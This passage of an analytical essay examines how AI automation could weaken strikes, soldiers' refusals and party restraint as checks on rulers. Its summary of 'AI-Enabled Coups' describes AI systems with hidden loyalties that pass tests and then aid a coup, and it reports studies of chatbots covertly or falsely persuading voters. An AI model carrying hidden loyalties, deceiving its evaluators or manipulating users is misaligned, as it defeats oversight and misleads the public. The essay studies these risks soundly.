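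When the union's turn came, pro-government militants attacked its headquarters and the government shut it out of wage talks. In December 2025 it announced a general strike for 21 January 2026. The strike could cripple public services and strain a government already short of money, according to Arab News' *Tunisia’s powerful UGTT union announces a nationwide strike on January 21* (2025). But the union's leader, Noureddine Taboubi, resigned on 23 December. The legal deadline for giving notice of the strike was 10 January, according to Tunisie Numérique's *Strike in limbo and resignation unresolved*, and Taboubi did not return to work until 14 January. The strike did not go ahead.

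Early in 2026 the government also suspended the deduction of union dues from wages. Belhaj (2026) describes the results in *L'UGTT en crise financière*. The union now depends much more on members who choose to pay. It stopped allowances for its national executive, put its leader's official car up for sale and closed local offices because it was months behind on the rent.

The UGTT's new leader, Slaheddine Selmi, took over in March hoping to restore talks with the government. By September the union was preparing its branches for a general strike (Belhaj, 2026, *Tunisie : L’UGTT durcit le ton et prépare ses structures*). In November it called a private-sector "day of anger" and two marches in Tunis. It planned the 17 December march with other organizations to defend public and individual freedoms (WKB, 2026, *L’UGTT annonce une marche nationale le 17 décembre*). Selmi considers this one of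 the most delicate periods in the union's history, according to Fethi (2026, *UGTT : Une marche syndicale à Tunis le 5 décembre*).

Tunisia still runs on human labor, so a general strike would probably hurt the government about as much as it did in 2019. The chance that the union could mount one fell because its leaders had quarreled, its income had shrunk and its potential allies had already suffered their own defeats. AI threatens to reduce the loss that a strike imposes, which is the other half of the deterrence condition.

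### Do rulers grant rights because they need people?

The worry about AI often rests on the historical claim that governments came to respect ordinary people because they needed their work, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states paid for schools to get a skilled workforce and extended political rights to get motivated armies. Even autocrats had to keep enough people cooperating for the economy and administration to function. In this view, elections are only the visible part of popular control, and the state's daily dependence on its citizens may matter more.

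If AI does most of the work, it will also produce most of the income that governments tax. A government could then restrict rights without endangering its revenue, and unions would lose leverage because employers could use AI instead of their members. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to soldiers and officials who refuse orders. In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their incentive to invest in people, much as some oil-rich states have neglected their citizens.

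A formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce, shows how the tax side could change. It gives the most that taxes on labor can raise as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, labor taxes can raise at most 46% of output. That maximum falls to 18% if capital's share rises to 80%, and to about 5% if it rises to 95%. By this formula, a state could collect little from wages in a highly automated economy, and governments normally stay well below the maximum.

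Irwin and colleagues propose replacing the lost revenue with a tax on the use of AI models. The tax could pay for hospitals and pensions, but the government would still not depend on workers, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Rulers have often needed people's labor without granting them rights. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and the Soviet Union needed its miners and steelworkers but banned independent unions. Dependence gave workers something to withhold, but they had to organize before they could use it. People can also have influence without working. Retired people cannot strike, but they vote, so democratic governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. That protection lasts only as long as elections do, so losing the power to strike would be most dangerous where a government was already trying to avoid answering to voters.

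### What oil states can tell us

Oil is the closest historical test, since it can give a government money that few citizens help produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for three explanations, all of which have obvious counterparts in an economy run by AI. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens the demand for a say in government. It also pays for police and soldiers. Finally, it can bring wealth without moving people into the industrial and service jobs where they might organize.

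Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing one country with another is misleading because oil states may differ from the rest in lasting ways unrelated to oil. For example, weak institutions might keep a country from developing other industries and so leave it dependent on oil. They instead followed countries over long periods and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their tests even suggested that resources helped democracy.

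In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. Before then, much of the profit had gone abroad. If that is right, the political effect depends on who receives the money. AI profits would free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government could tax or seize those profits. If private companies kept them, the government might come to depend on those companies instead.

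Given this disagreement, the oil comparison shows a danger but not an inevitable one. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the comparison may also understate the problem, because even oil states have needed workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, and the Shah left in January 1979. A fairly small group of workers could do so much harm because the state relied on a single source of income.

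### When AI weakens a strike and when it strengthens one

Suppose strikers produce 20% of a country's output and AI can do 80% of their work during the strike. The strike would then cut output by 4% instead of 20%, because only a fifth of the strikers' work would go undone.

In the earlier example, the government gained 10 from banning independent unions and risked losing 30. The same 80% cut would reduce the possible loss to 6, too little to deter the ban. Deterrence fails well before the cut reaches 80%. If resistance has a 50% chance of being effective, deterrence fails once AI can cover a third of the strikers' tasks.

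This arithmetic makes two assumptions that are often false: that AI can replace the tasks one by one, and that the remaining fifth is no more important than the rest. In a port where every container passes through twenty steps in sequence, AI might take over nineteen of them and double the port's traffic, while people still carry out the last one, a safety inspection. The inspectors could always halt the port, but their strike would now stop twice as much trade, and the port would no longer employ other dockers who might fill in for them. People who repair power lines or keep data centers running might hold a similar position in an economy full of AI.

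Such workers would be powerful, but they could not easily replace a mass union as defenders of everyone's rights. Because they would be few, a government could afford to pay them generously, and they might take the money and ignore a ban on someone else's newspaper. The government could also try to break their strikes. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work. The more an employer depends on one group of workers, the more it gains by automating their jobs.

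### How far automation has gone

AI has improved fastest at work that people do on a computer. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

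Automation of physical work is further behind, but it is advancing too. In a demonstration that Google DeepMind described in November 2026, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is a narrow task in an orderly place, much simpler than running a hospital ward or repairing a railway in the rain.

AI's effects on employment have appeared first among young workers. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. Irwin and colleagues call this a rise in unemployment, but the study measured employment. A union in such an occupation might shrink even if its current members kept their jobs, because fewer young people would be there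 to join.

Some researchers expect a slow transition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will take decades, because organizations, laws and habits change more slowly than software. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming this happens this century. But when the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI predictions in October 2026, he found that almost all forecasters had expected too little progress.

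Slow adoption of AI would protect strike power less than it seems to, because AI may be able to cover more of a government's work during a strike than it does on an ordinary day. A ministry that has put off automating its offices to avoid a fight with its staff has less reason to wait once they have walked out. But an employer that has never used AI for a job will struggle to set it up in the first week of a strike, when the people who know how the job works are on strike. Unions therefore have reason to watch for backup AI systems as well as layoffs.

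### What unions have won

In October 2024 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts closed the ports for three days. The following February they ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment and ties new semi-automated cranes to guaranteed jobs. The contract preserves their ability to close the ports again, at least until it expires in 2030.

SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, went further in the video game contract that its members ratified in July 2025 after a strike of almost eleven months. Companies need a performer's consent to create a digital replica, and performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without that clause, a studio could keep producing a striking actor's lines with a copy of the actor's voice. The clause would give strikers less protection against a wholly synthetic voice that didn't copy any union member.

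Bell and Korinek (2024) recommend in *AI's economic peril to democracy* that governments promote unions and give workers a say over new technology, especially in the white-collar fields that AI is likely to disrupt. The dockworkers and actors won their terms while their employers still needed them. Office workers face the most capable AI, and in many countries their unions are weak or don't exist, so they may have to build an organization and use it before they lose their leverage.

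## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse

A strike makes governing harder, but a government can often withstand that as long as its police and soldiers obey. Many protest movements have won only when those forces stopped obeying. In October 2000, Serbian police ignored orders to fire on the crowds that had come to Belgrade to force out President Slobodan Milošević. One officer later explained that he knew his children would be in the crowd.

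Most refusals are quiet. A ruler who wants to close a newspaper needs a lawyer to draft the order, a commander to accept it and officers to lock the doors. Any of them can stall, do the job badly or warn the editor. If AI did their work, the ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

### Why crowds need help from inside

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled the best-known data on protest movements for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to topple a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is mainly because peaceful campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so more of the participants have relatives in the army or government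 ministries. Campaigns that won over part of the security forces were much more likely to succeed.

Success probably caused some of those defections, rather than the other way around, since soldiers tend to abandon a government that is about to fall. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014), found that officers mostly tried to join whichever side they expected other officers to join. A large crowd can change that expectation even if it persuades nobody that the government is wrong.

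The data also led to the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has survived once 3.5% of its population took part in a protest at its peak. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) qualifies the claim, saying the figure describes past movements and is not a target that guarantees success. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it, and organization and momentum probably matter about as much as size. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) adds that the rule doesn't account for what allows so many people to protest peacefully in the first place. For example, a government that lets millions march may already be losing control.

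At least one movement passed the threshold and still failed. More than 6% of Bahrain's population joined the protests that began in 2011. The protesters were mostly Shia, while the security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni and included many foreign recruits. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates then sent forces too. Few members of these forces had relatives or neighbors among the protesters. An automated force would have none, so Bahrain is a more useful precedent for AI than most of the successful movements.

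Protest movements were succeeding less often well before AI could have caused it. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that nonviolent revolutions succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Chenoweth partly blamed movements that relied on street marches instead of strikes and used social media to gather crowds without building organizations. The sociologist Alexei Anisin doubts the earlier success rates, arguing that the data omit failed peaceful uprisings and overlook stone-throwing and arson in some of the successful ones. His criticisms are reasons to be cautious about the percentages, but they don't cast much doubt on the importance of the security forces.

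### Six hours in Seoul

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree soon banned strikes, rallies and all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether at least 151 of the 300 lawmakers could meet and vote before soldiers stopped them.

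Police closed the Assembly's gates, so some lawmakers climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there and asked citizens to come. A few thousand people came, blocked military vehicles and argued with soldiers. Inside, parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the troops. Just after 1 a.m., all 190 lawmakers present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

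The lawmakers had this much time partly because people in the army hesitated. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command three times refused to let the special forces' helicopters into restricted airspace, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, but Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who received a similar order from his own commander, testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Soldiers on their way to the election commission dawdled, some at convenience stores.

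Civilian officials refused as well. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that a general had read him a list of people to track down for arrest, and that he did not act on it. Ryu Hyuk, a senior Justice Ministry official, resigned instead of attending a meeting on martial law. The police largely followed their chiefs' orders.

Some of the officers who described their reluctance had reason to exaggerate it because they faced prosecution. But the Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, also found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

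Kim, Kwak, Cho and Hong could each have obeyed, and the plan depended on their doing so. The lawmakers and the crowd, who had no orders to refuse, depended on the restraint of people who did. A few hundred special forces soldiers could soon have got past the furniture blocking their way and emptied the chamber. The crowd outside, about 0.01% of the population, could not have beaten the army, but it could make soldiers slow and reluctant to act. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called an indefinite general strike on the morning of 4 December, too late to affect the night's events. The strike added to the pressure on the Assembly, which voted to impeach Yoon on 14 December.

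If software had cleared the flights, the helicopters would have arrived 40 minutes earlier, probably before enough lawmakers had reached the chamber to vote. Machines guarding the doors might have kept them closed. Yoon would still have had to explain himself to voters and foreign governments the next day, but without a parliamentary vote against him.

### Fewer people to persuade

The more people who have to know about an unlawful plan, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of doing so. If 200 people have to know, the chance that at least one exposes the plan is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If AI reduces the number to 10, the chance falls to about 18%. The 2% is invented, and real people influence one another, so one refusal may encourage more. A refusal may also achieve nothing. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to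 lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him and sent the troops under another commander.

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Software that can transcribe calls, read messages and recognize faces could do much of that work with a small staff. Governments can use the results to break up groups before they act, and fewer people would know whom the government was watching.

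Technology changes policing and combat partly by moving officers and soldiers away from the people they act against. An officer in front of a crowd can see who is in it and notice when colleagues step back. A camera network can identify protesters and issue fines the next day without any officer facing the crowd. A drone pilot may be hundreds of miles away, and an autonomous drone can fire without a person deciding on each shot.

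Governments can automate officials' work without advanced AI, as Australia did with its "Robodebt" system. Between 2015 and 2019, the system compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with averages calculated from their annual tax records, and sent debt notices when the two disagreed. Staff had previously looked into such discrepancies themselves. The averaging was unlawful, and the government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Some staff objected, but the system could send notices without their agreement.

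Replacing many people with copies of one AI model also makes refusals less independent of each other. Two hundred officials with different consciences, careers and families may respond differently to an order, but two hundred copies of a model share the same training, so if one obeys, the others probably will too. If there is a 2% chance that the model's training makes it refuse, the chance that any copy refuses stays close to 2% however many copies are added. This uniformity could help if developers trained the model to refuse, because every copy might then stop at once.

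### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought developed this worry most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, even when a small group planned it, and that AI more capable than humans could remove that need. A handful of people, or even one, might then take over an established democracy.

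Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. In one, a head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and the danger would become obvious only when the leader gave an unlawful order and nobody was left to refuse it.

Another danger is that an AI system could have a secret loyalty to someone other than its apparent owner. The head of an AI company could train a system to behave normally in every test and then help with a coup after the military had installed it in robots. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, this system could pass its loyalty on to the next one, and few human engineers would be in a position to notice.

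In the third route, a few people inside an AI company or government might have exclusive use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. Even without robots or hidden instructions, they could use these systems to gain power step by step until a coup was easy.

The first route, replacing an army, follows most directly from the history of defection and is the slowest. It takes years, involves budgets and contracts, and gives soldiers and legislators plenty of time to object. The other two could be faster but depend on stronger assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how well a few people could hide it. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers,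 which would bring back some of the variety that a single model lacks.

### How far force and administration are automated

Armed forces are buying many more autonomous machines, but they still employ the people who could refuse. On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send President Donald Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

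The command is intended for foreign war, and nothing in the memo suggests a domestic role. It matters here because it would put a large automated force under the control of fewer people. Creating a combatant command normally requires an act of Congress, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass one. In a June letter, before the announcement, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned oversight of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon drone organization, asking whether it had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm.

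AI is also changing office work in the Pentagon, though so far it mostly assists employees. The department's 2026 AI strategy requires it to give personnel the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. An official who uses AI to draft an order can still decline to send it. That protection weakens if the department decides it needs fewer officials.

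International rules on autonomous weapons are at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and the convention works by consensus.

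Even a strict agreement might give protesters little protection. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but its amended text excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government could accept limits on autonomous weapons in war and still use them against a crowd in its capital, unless its own laws or human rights treaties prohibited it.

### Machines that still need people

Automated forces need fuel, spare parts, repairs and people who understand the machines. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, which soldiers steered from a distance. The memo on the new American command also set a deadline for guidance on career fields in robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need many specialists.

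These specialists could refuse too, but their refusal might take effect more slowly than that of a soldier, who can stop shooting at once. If a mechanic walks out, the drones may keep flying until something breaks, and a government might need them for only one night. Mechanics' refusal is therefore probably a better safeguard against a long occupation than against a coup. Operators have more immediate control, but a ruler can choose a small group of them for loyalty and pay them well.

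### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces people who could refuse orders, developers might build refusal into the AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey whoever directs them without regard for the law. They propose that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws even when users instruct them otherwise, and consider this most important for agents that exercise government power. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents, much as it does on human officials, but would not need to grant them rights.

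The events in Seoul suggest where this might work. A South Korean president may declare martial law in some circumstances, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule Yoon's declaration unconstitutional. An AI system would have struggled to settle that question in minutes. The order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber was much easier to judge, because the constitution gives the National Assembly the power to end martial law. A system that could recognize a few clear violations would have been useful that night even if it could not judge the declaration itself.

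To refuse, an AI system would also need to know what was happening. Colonel Cho knew what his troops had been sent to do when he told them to stay on the far side of the bridge. An AI system asked to approve a flight, but told nothing about the passengers, might find nothing unlawful in the request. A careful plotter could divide the work so that each system received only a harmless piece. Governments have done this to human officials for centuries, but officials can learn more by talking to each other and watching the news.

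Legality is a limited standard. A ruler with a compliant legislature can make repression lawful, and government lawyers can write opinions that make doubtful orders look valid. Soldiers have sometimes refused orders that their country's law allowed because they would not shoot at their neighbors. An AI system that strictly followed the law would carry out those orders.

### Who would control the refusal?

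In 2026 a dispute tested whether an AI developer can impose limits on a government. Anthropic's contracts allowed the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to use its Claude models for national security, but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused the term on 26 February. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment of professional troops.

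Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company and found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse expects the court to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

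The appeals judges disagreed about how to view a developer's refusal. At an earlier hearing in the California case, a government lawyer had said that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the military was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old ones. It considered the company's good intentions legally irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, viewing Anthropic as an honest contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same "supply chain risk" label, according to Bot Mutiny.

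In this case, the Pentagon demanded only lawful uses, and Anthropic's two limits went further than the law required. But a promise to use AI lawfully restrains a government only if someone outside it can decide what is lawful, and day to day the department's own lawyers decide. The majority's worry was also reasonable, since voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, and few people would want a company to have the power to switch off an army's software. Anthropic wrote that operational decisions belong to the military. Davidson and colleagues would add that a company's leaders might be the ones planning the coup.

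Letting the executive decide which orders AI systems refuse would be worse, since refusals are usually needed to restrain the executive. A legislature could instead write a short list of required refusals into law, such as refusing to help detain legislators or defy a final court ruling. Outside testers could check each new model against the list, and changing the list could require the consent of more than one branch of government. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models would leave little time for that testing.

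The effect of a supplier's refusal also depends on its timing. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, far longer than the roughly six hours that Yoon's martial law lasted. A ruler could not easily replace a military's AI in the middle of a coup, so a refusal built in beforehand might outlast the attempt. But a ruler who planned ahead could switch to a more obedient supplier months earlier, and the change would look like an ordinary procurement decision.

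## Political parties when AI does the campaigning

Party leaders can't win elections or govern alone. They need people to approve candidates, run local branches, knock on doors and vote for their bills, and any of these people can refuse. A party can therefore restrain its own leader long before soldiers have to decide whether to obey an unlawful order. AI can now do part of the party's work, so leaders may need fewer of these people. The same AI could help a new party compete without many members or much money.

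### How a party restrains its leader

Control of nominations is the strongest restraint. In most parliamentary systems, candidates have little chance of winning without a party's endorsement. A legislator who votes against the leader can still run again if local branches choose the candidates, but the vote may end the legislator's career if the leader chooses them.

Between 2002 and 2010, while in opposition in Hungary, Viktor Orbán changed the constitution of his party, Fidesz. According to CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023), the changes gave him control over the choice of local party leaders, all parliamentary candidates and the head of the party's group in parliament. Fidesz then won enough seats to change the national constitution, and few people in the party could stop Orbán from weakening the Constitutional Court and the election commission.

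Local officers can restrain a leader because their careers don't depend entirely on that leader. A mayor who hopes to stay in politics for another 20 years has reason to object to anything that will make the party lose later elections. Volunteers can restrain a leader by staying home, and they rarely need to organize this because disappointed people stop turning up. The British Labour Party lost more than a fifth of its members in 2025, and activists said significantly fewer people went canvassing in the 2026 elections, according to LabourList's *Labour membership drops by more than a fifth in 2025* (2026).

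Legislators have the most direct power if they act together. In July 2022 more than 50 British ministers and aides resigned within about two days, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced his departure. Some lawmakers from President Yoon's own party helped end martial law in South Korea. Legislators also face a collective action problem, because the first rebel risks losing a nomination, but a leader can hardly punish 50 at once.

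A party's objections also inform voters. Many people can't tell whether a new law on judicial appointments endangers democracy, so they look to politicians they already trust. The political scientist Erica Frantz made this point in a 2026 interview for the Kellogg Institute's *Democracy Paradox Podcast*. She argued that when a party unites behind its leader, attacks on institutions can seem normal. When members of the leader's own party object, people who would ignore the opposition's warnings may take notice, which eases the coordination problem.

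### Parties that serve one person

A personalist party exists mainly to serve its leader's career and cannot restrain that leader. Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright argue in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024) that such parties help elected leaders dismantle democracy from within. Their data cover the parties of democratically elected leaders from 1991 to 2020. According to CNAS, elected incumbents caused 64% of democratic breakdowns in the 2010s, and coups caused the other 36%.

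The three set out their measure and early results in a report, *Personalism in Democracies* (2021). They assessed each leader on ten items, which a statistical model combined into a single score. Eight concern the leader's history before taking office, such as whether the leader founded the party, had held local office for it and how long he or she had belonged to it. The other two are expert ratings of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays the leader as extraordinary. Founding the party and having little experience in an established one were the most informative signs of personalism.

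Relying mostly on the past avoids a circular argument. If the score depended on how leaders treated courts and journalists in office, it would partly measure the damage it was supposed to predict.

Frantz and colleagues give several reasons why politicians in personalist parties fail to resist their leader. They don't have years of experience working together, so they find it harder to organize. Many owe their positions to the leader and could not win without the leader's name. Leaders of these parties also tend to fill high offices with relatives and other loyalists.

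Democracy collapsed under 12.5% of leaders who had founded their own party and 3.9% of other leaders. Steep declines, in which a country's democracy score fell by at least 10% during the leader's tenure, were also about three times as common under founders (8.9% against 2.9%). But young and fragile democracies are more likely to elect such leaders. When the researchers adjusted for this and compared each country with itself over time, the chance of a steep decline was just over 1% a year at low levels of personalism and about 2.2% at high levels. Over eight years, those rates would add up to about 8% and 16%.

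These adjustments do not settle whether the party causes the decline. A corruption scandal or an economic collapse could both discredit the established parties and weaken support for the courts. Venezuelan voters had already turned away from their two traditional parties before Hugo Chávez won the 1998 election with a party of his own. A politician who plans to remove limits on presidential power also has good reason to avoid a party that might object, so founding a new one could be a result of that plan. The sample is also small, since only 27 leaders account for all the steep declines. Personalist parties are a useful warning sign of decline, but the evidence that they cause it is weaker.

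### Fewer members, but not everywhere

Parties were losing members long before AI could campaign. Van Biezen (2013) found that the number of party members in Europe's established democracies had almost halved on average since 1980. Van Haute reports in *Party membership in Europe* that the British Conservatives lost 84% of their members between 1990 and 2010, and the Danish Conservatives lost 66%. Van Haute adds that many studies exaggerate the decline by starting in 1945, when membership was unusually high, and that parties now keep more accurate lists.

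Recent membership figures are mixed. Britain's Labour Party had 532,046 members after its defeat in 2019, according to The Independent, and 264,754 at the end of 2025. But the Greens reported 186,441 members at the end of 2025, and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, now claims more than 270,000. In Germany, osna.fm's *German Party Membership Surges After 35 Years* reports that membership of the parties in parliament grew by 3.2% in 2024, part of the first sustained rise in 35 years. osna.fm's *CDU, CSU, SPD Each Down 2‑3% Amid Political Shift* reports that those three governing parties then shrank in 2025.

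Some leaders have run parties with almost no members. The Dutch politician Geert Wilders was the only member of his Party for Freedom when it was the largest party in the governing coalition, according to DutchNews' *Coalition party numbers dwindle, GL-PvdA and PvdD buck trend* (2025). Nobody else could vote on its leadership or rules. *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe* (Hefele and Muzergues, 2026) also describes "memberless" parties, highly personalized organizations that rely on digital tools, such as the one Emmanuel Macron founded in France.

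Online followers do not fully replace members. Van Haute reports that members do more of the demanding campaign work and recruit other supporters through everyday contacts. Parties that lose members tend to hire more staff, spend more and rely more on state subsidies. AI could make those substitutes much cheaper.

### Canvassing

Canvassers try to change people's minds and get their supporters to vote. AI is already better than skilled people at changing minds in typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

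The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professionals from a fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
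| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI persuaded people more than the debaters did, largely by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A party could therefore gain from an AI that made many claims without checking them.

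Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore get more from AI in the last weeks before a vote than in the middle of a term.

The participants were also paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will give a party that much time. A party, or an AI company that favored one, might instead try to slip its arguments into conversations people were already having with a chatbot.

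In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Everyone first used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

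The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert arguments had a barely significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to try it. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and added economic news to the app, but 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic. But participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances changed their minds no more than the others. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it. A company could make its chatbot push harder, or train it to be more persuasive instead of just changing its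 instructions, but users and outside testers would then be more likely to notice.

Taken together, the two studies suggest that getting voters to talk to an AI is harder than persuading those who do. If AI shifted support by 20 points among the people it talked to, but only 2% of voters agreed to talk, the overall result would change by 0.4 points. That could decide a close election, but it would not replace a party's other ways of reaching people. A volunteer can get neighbors to listen who would ignore an unfamiliar text message, so party members may stay useful for reaching voters even if AI argues better.

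### Other campaign work

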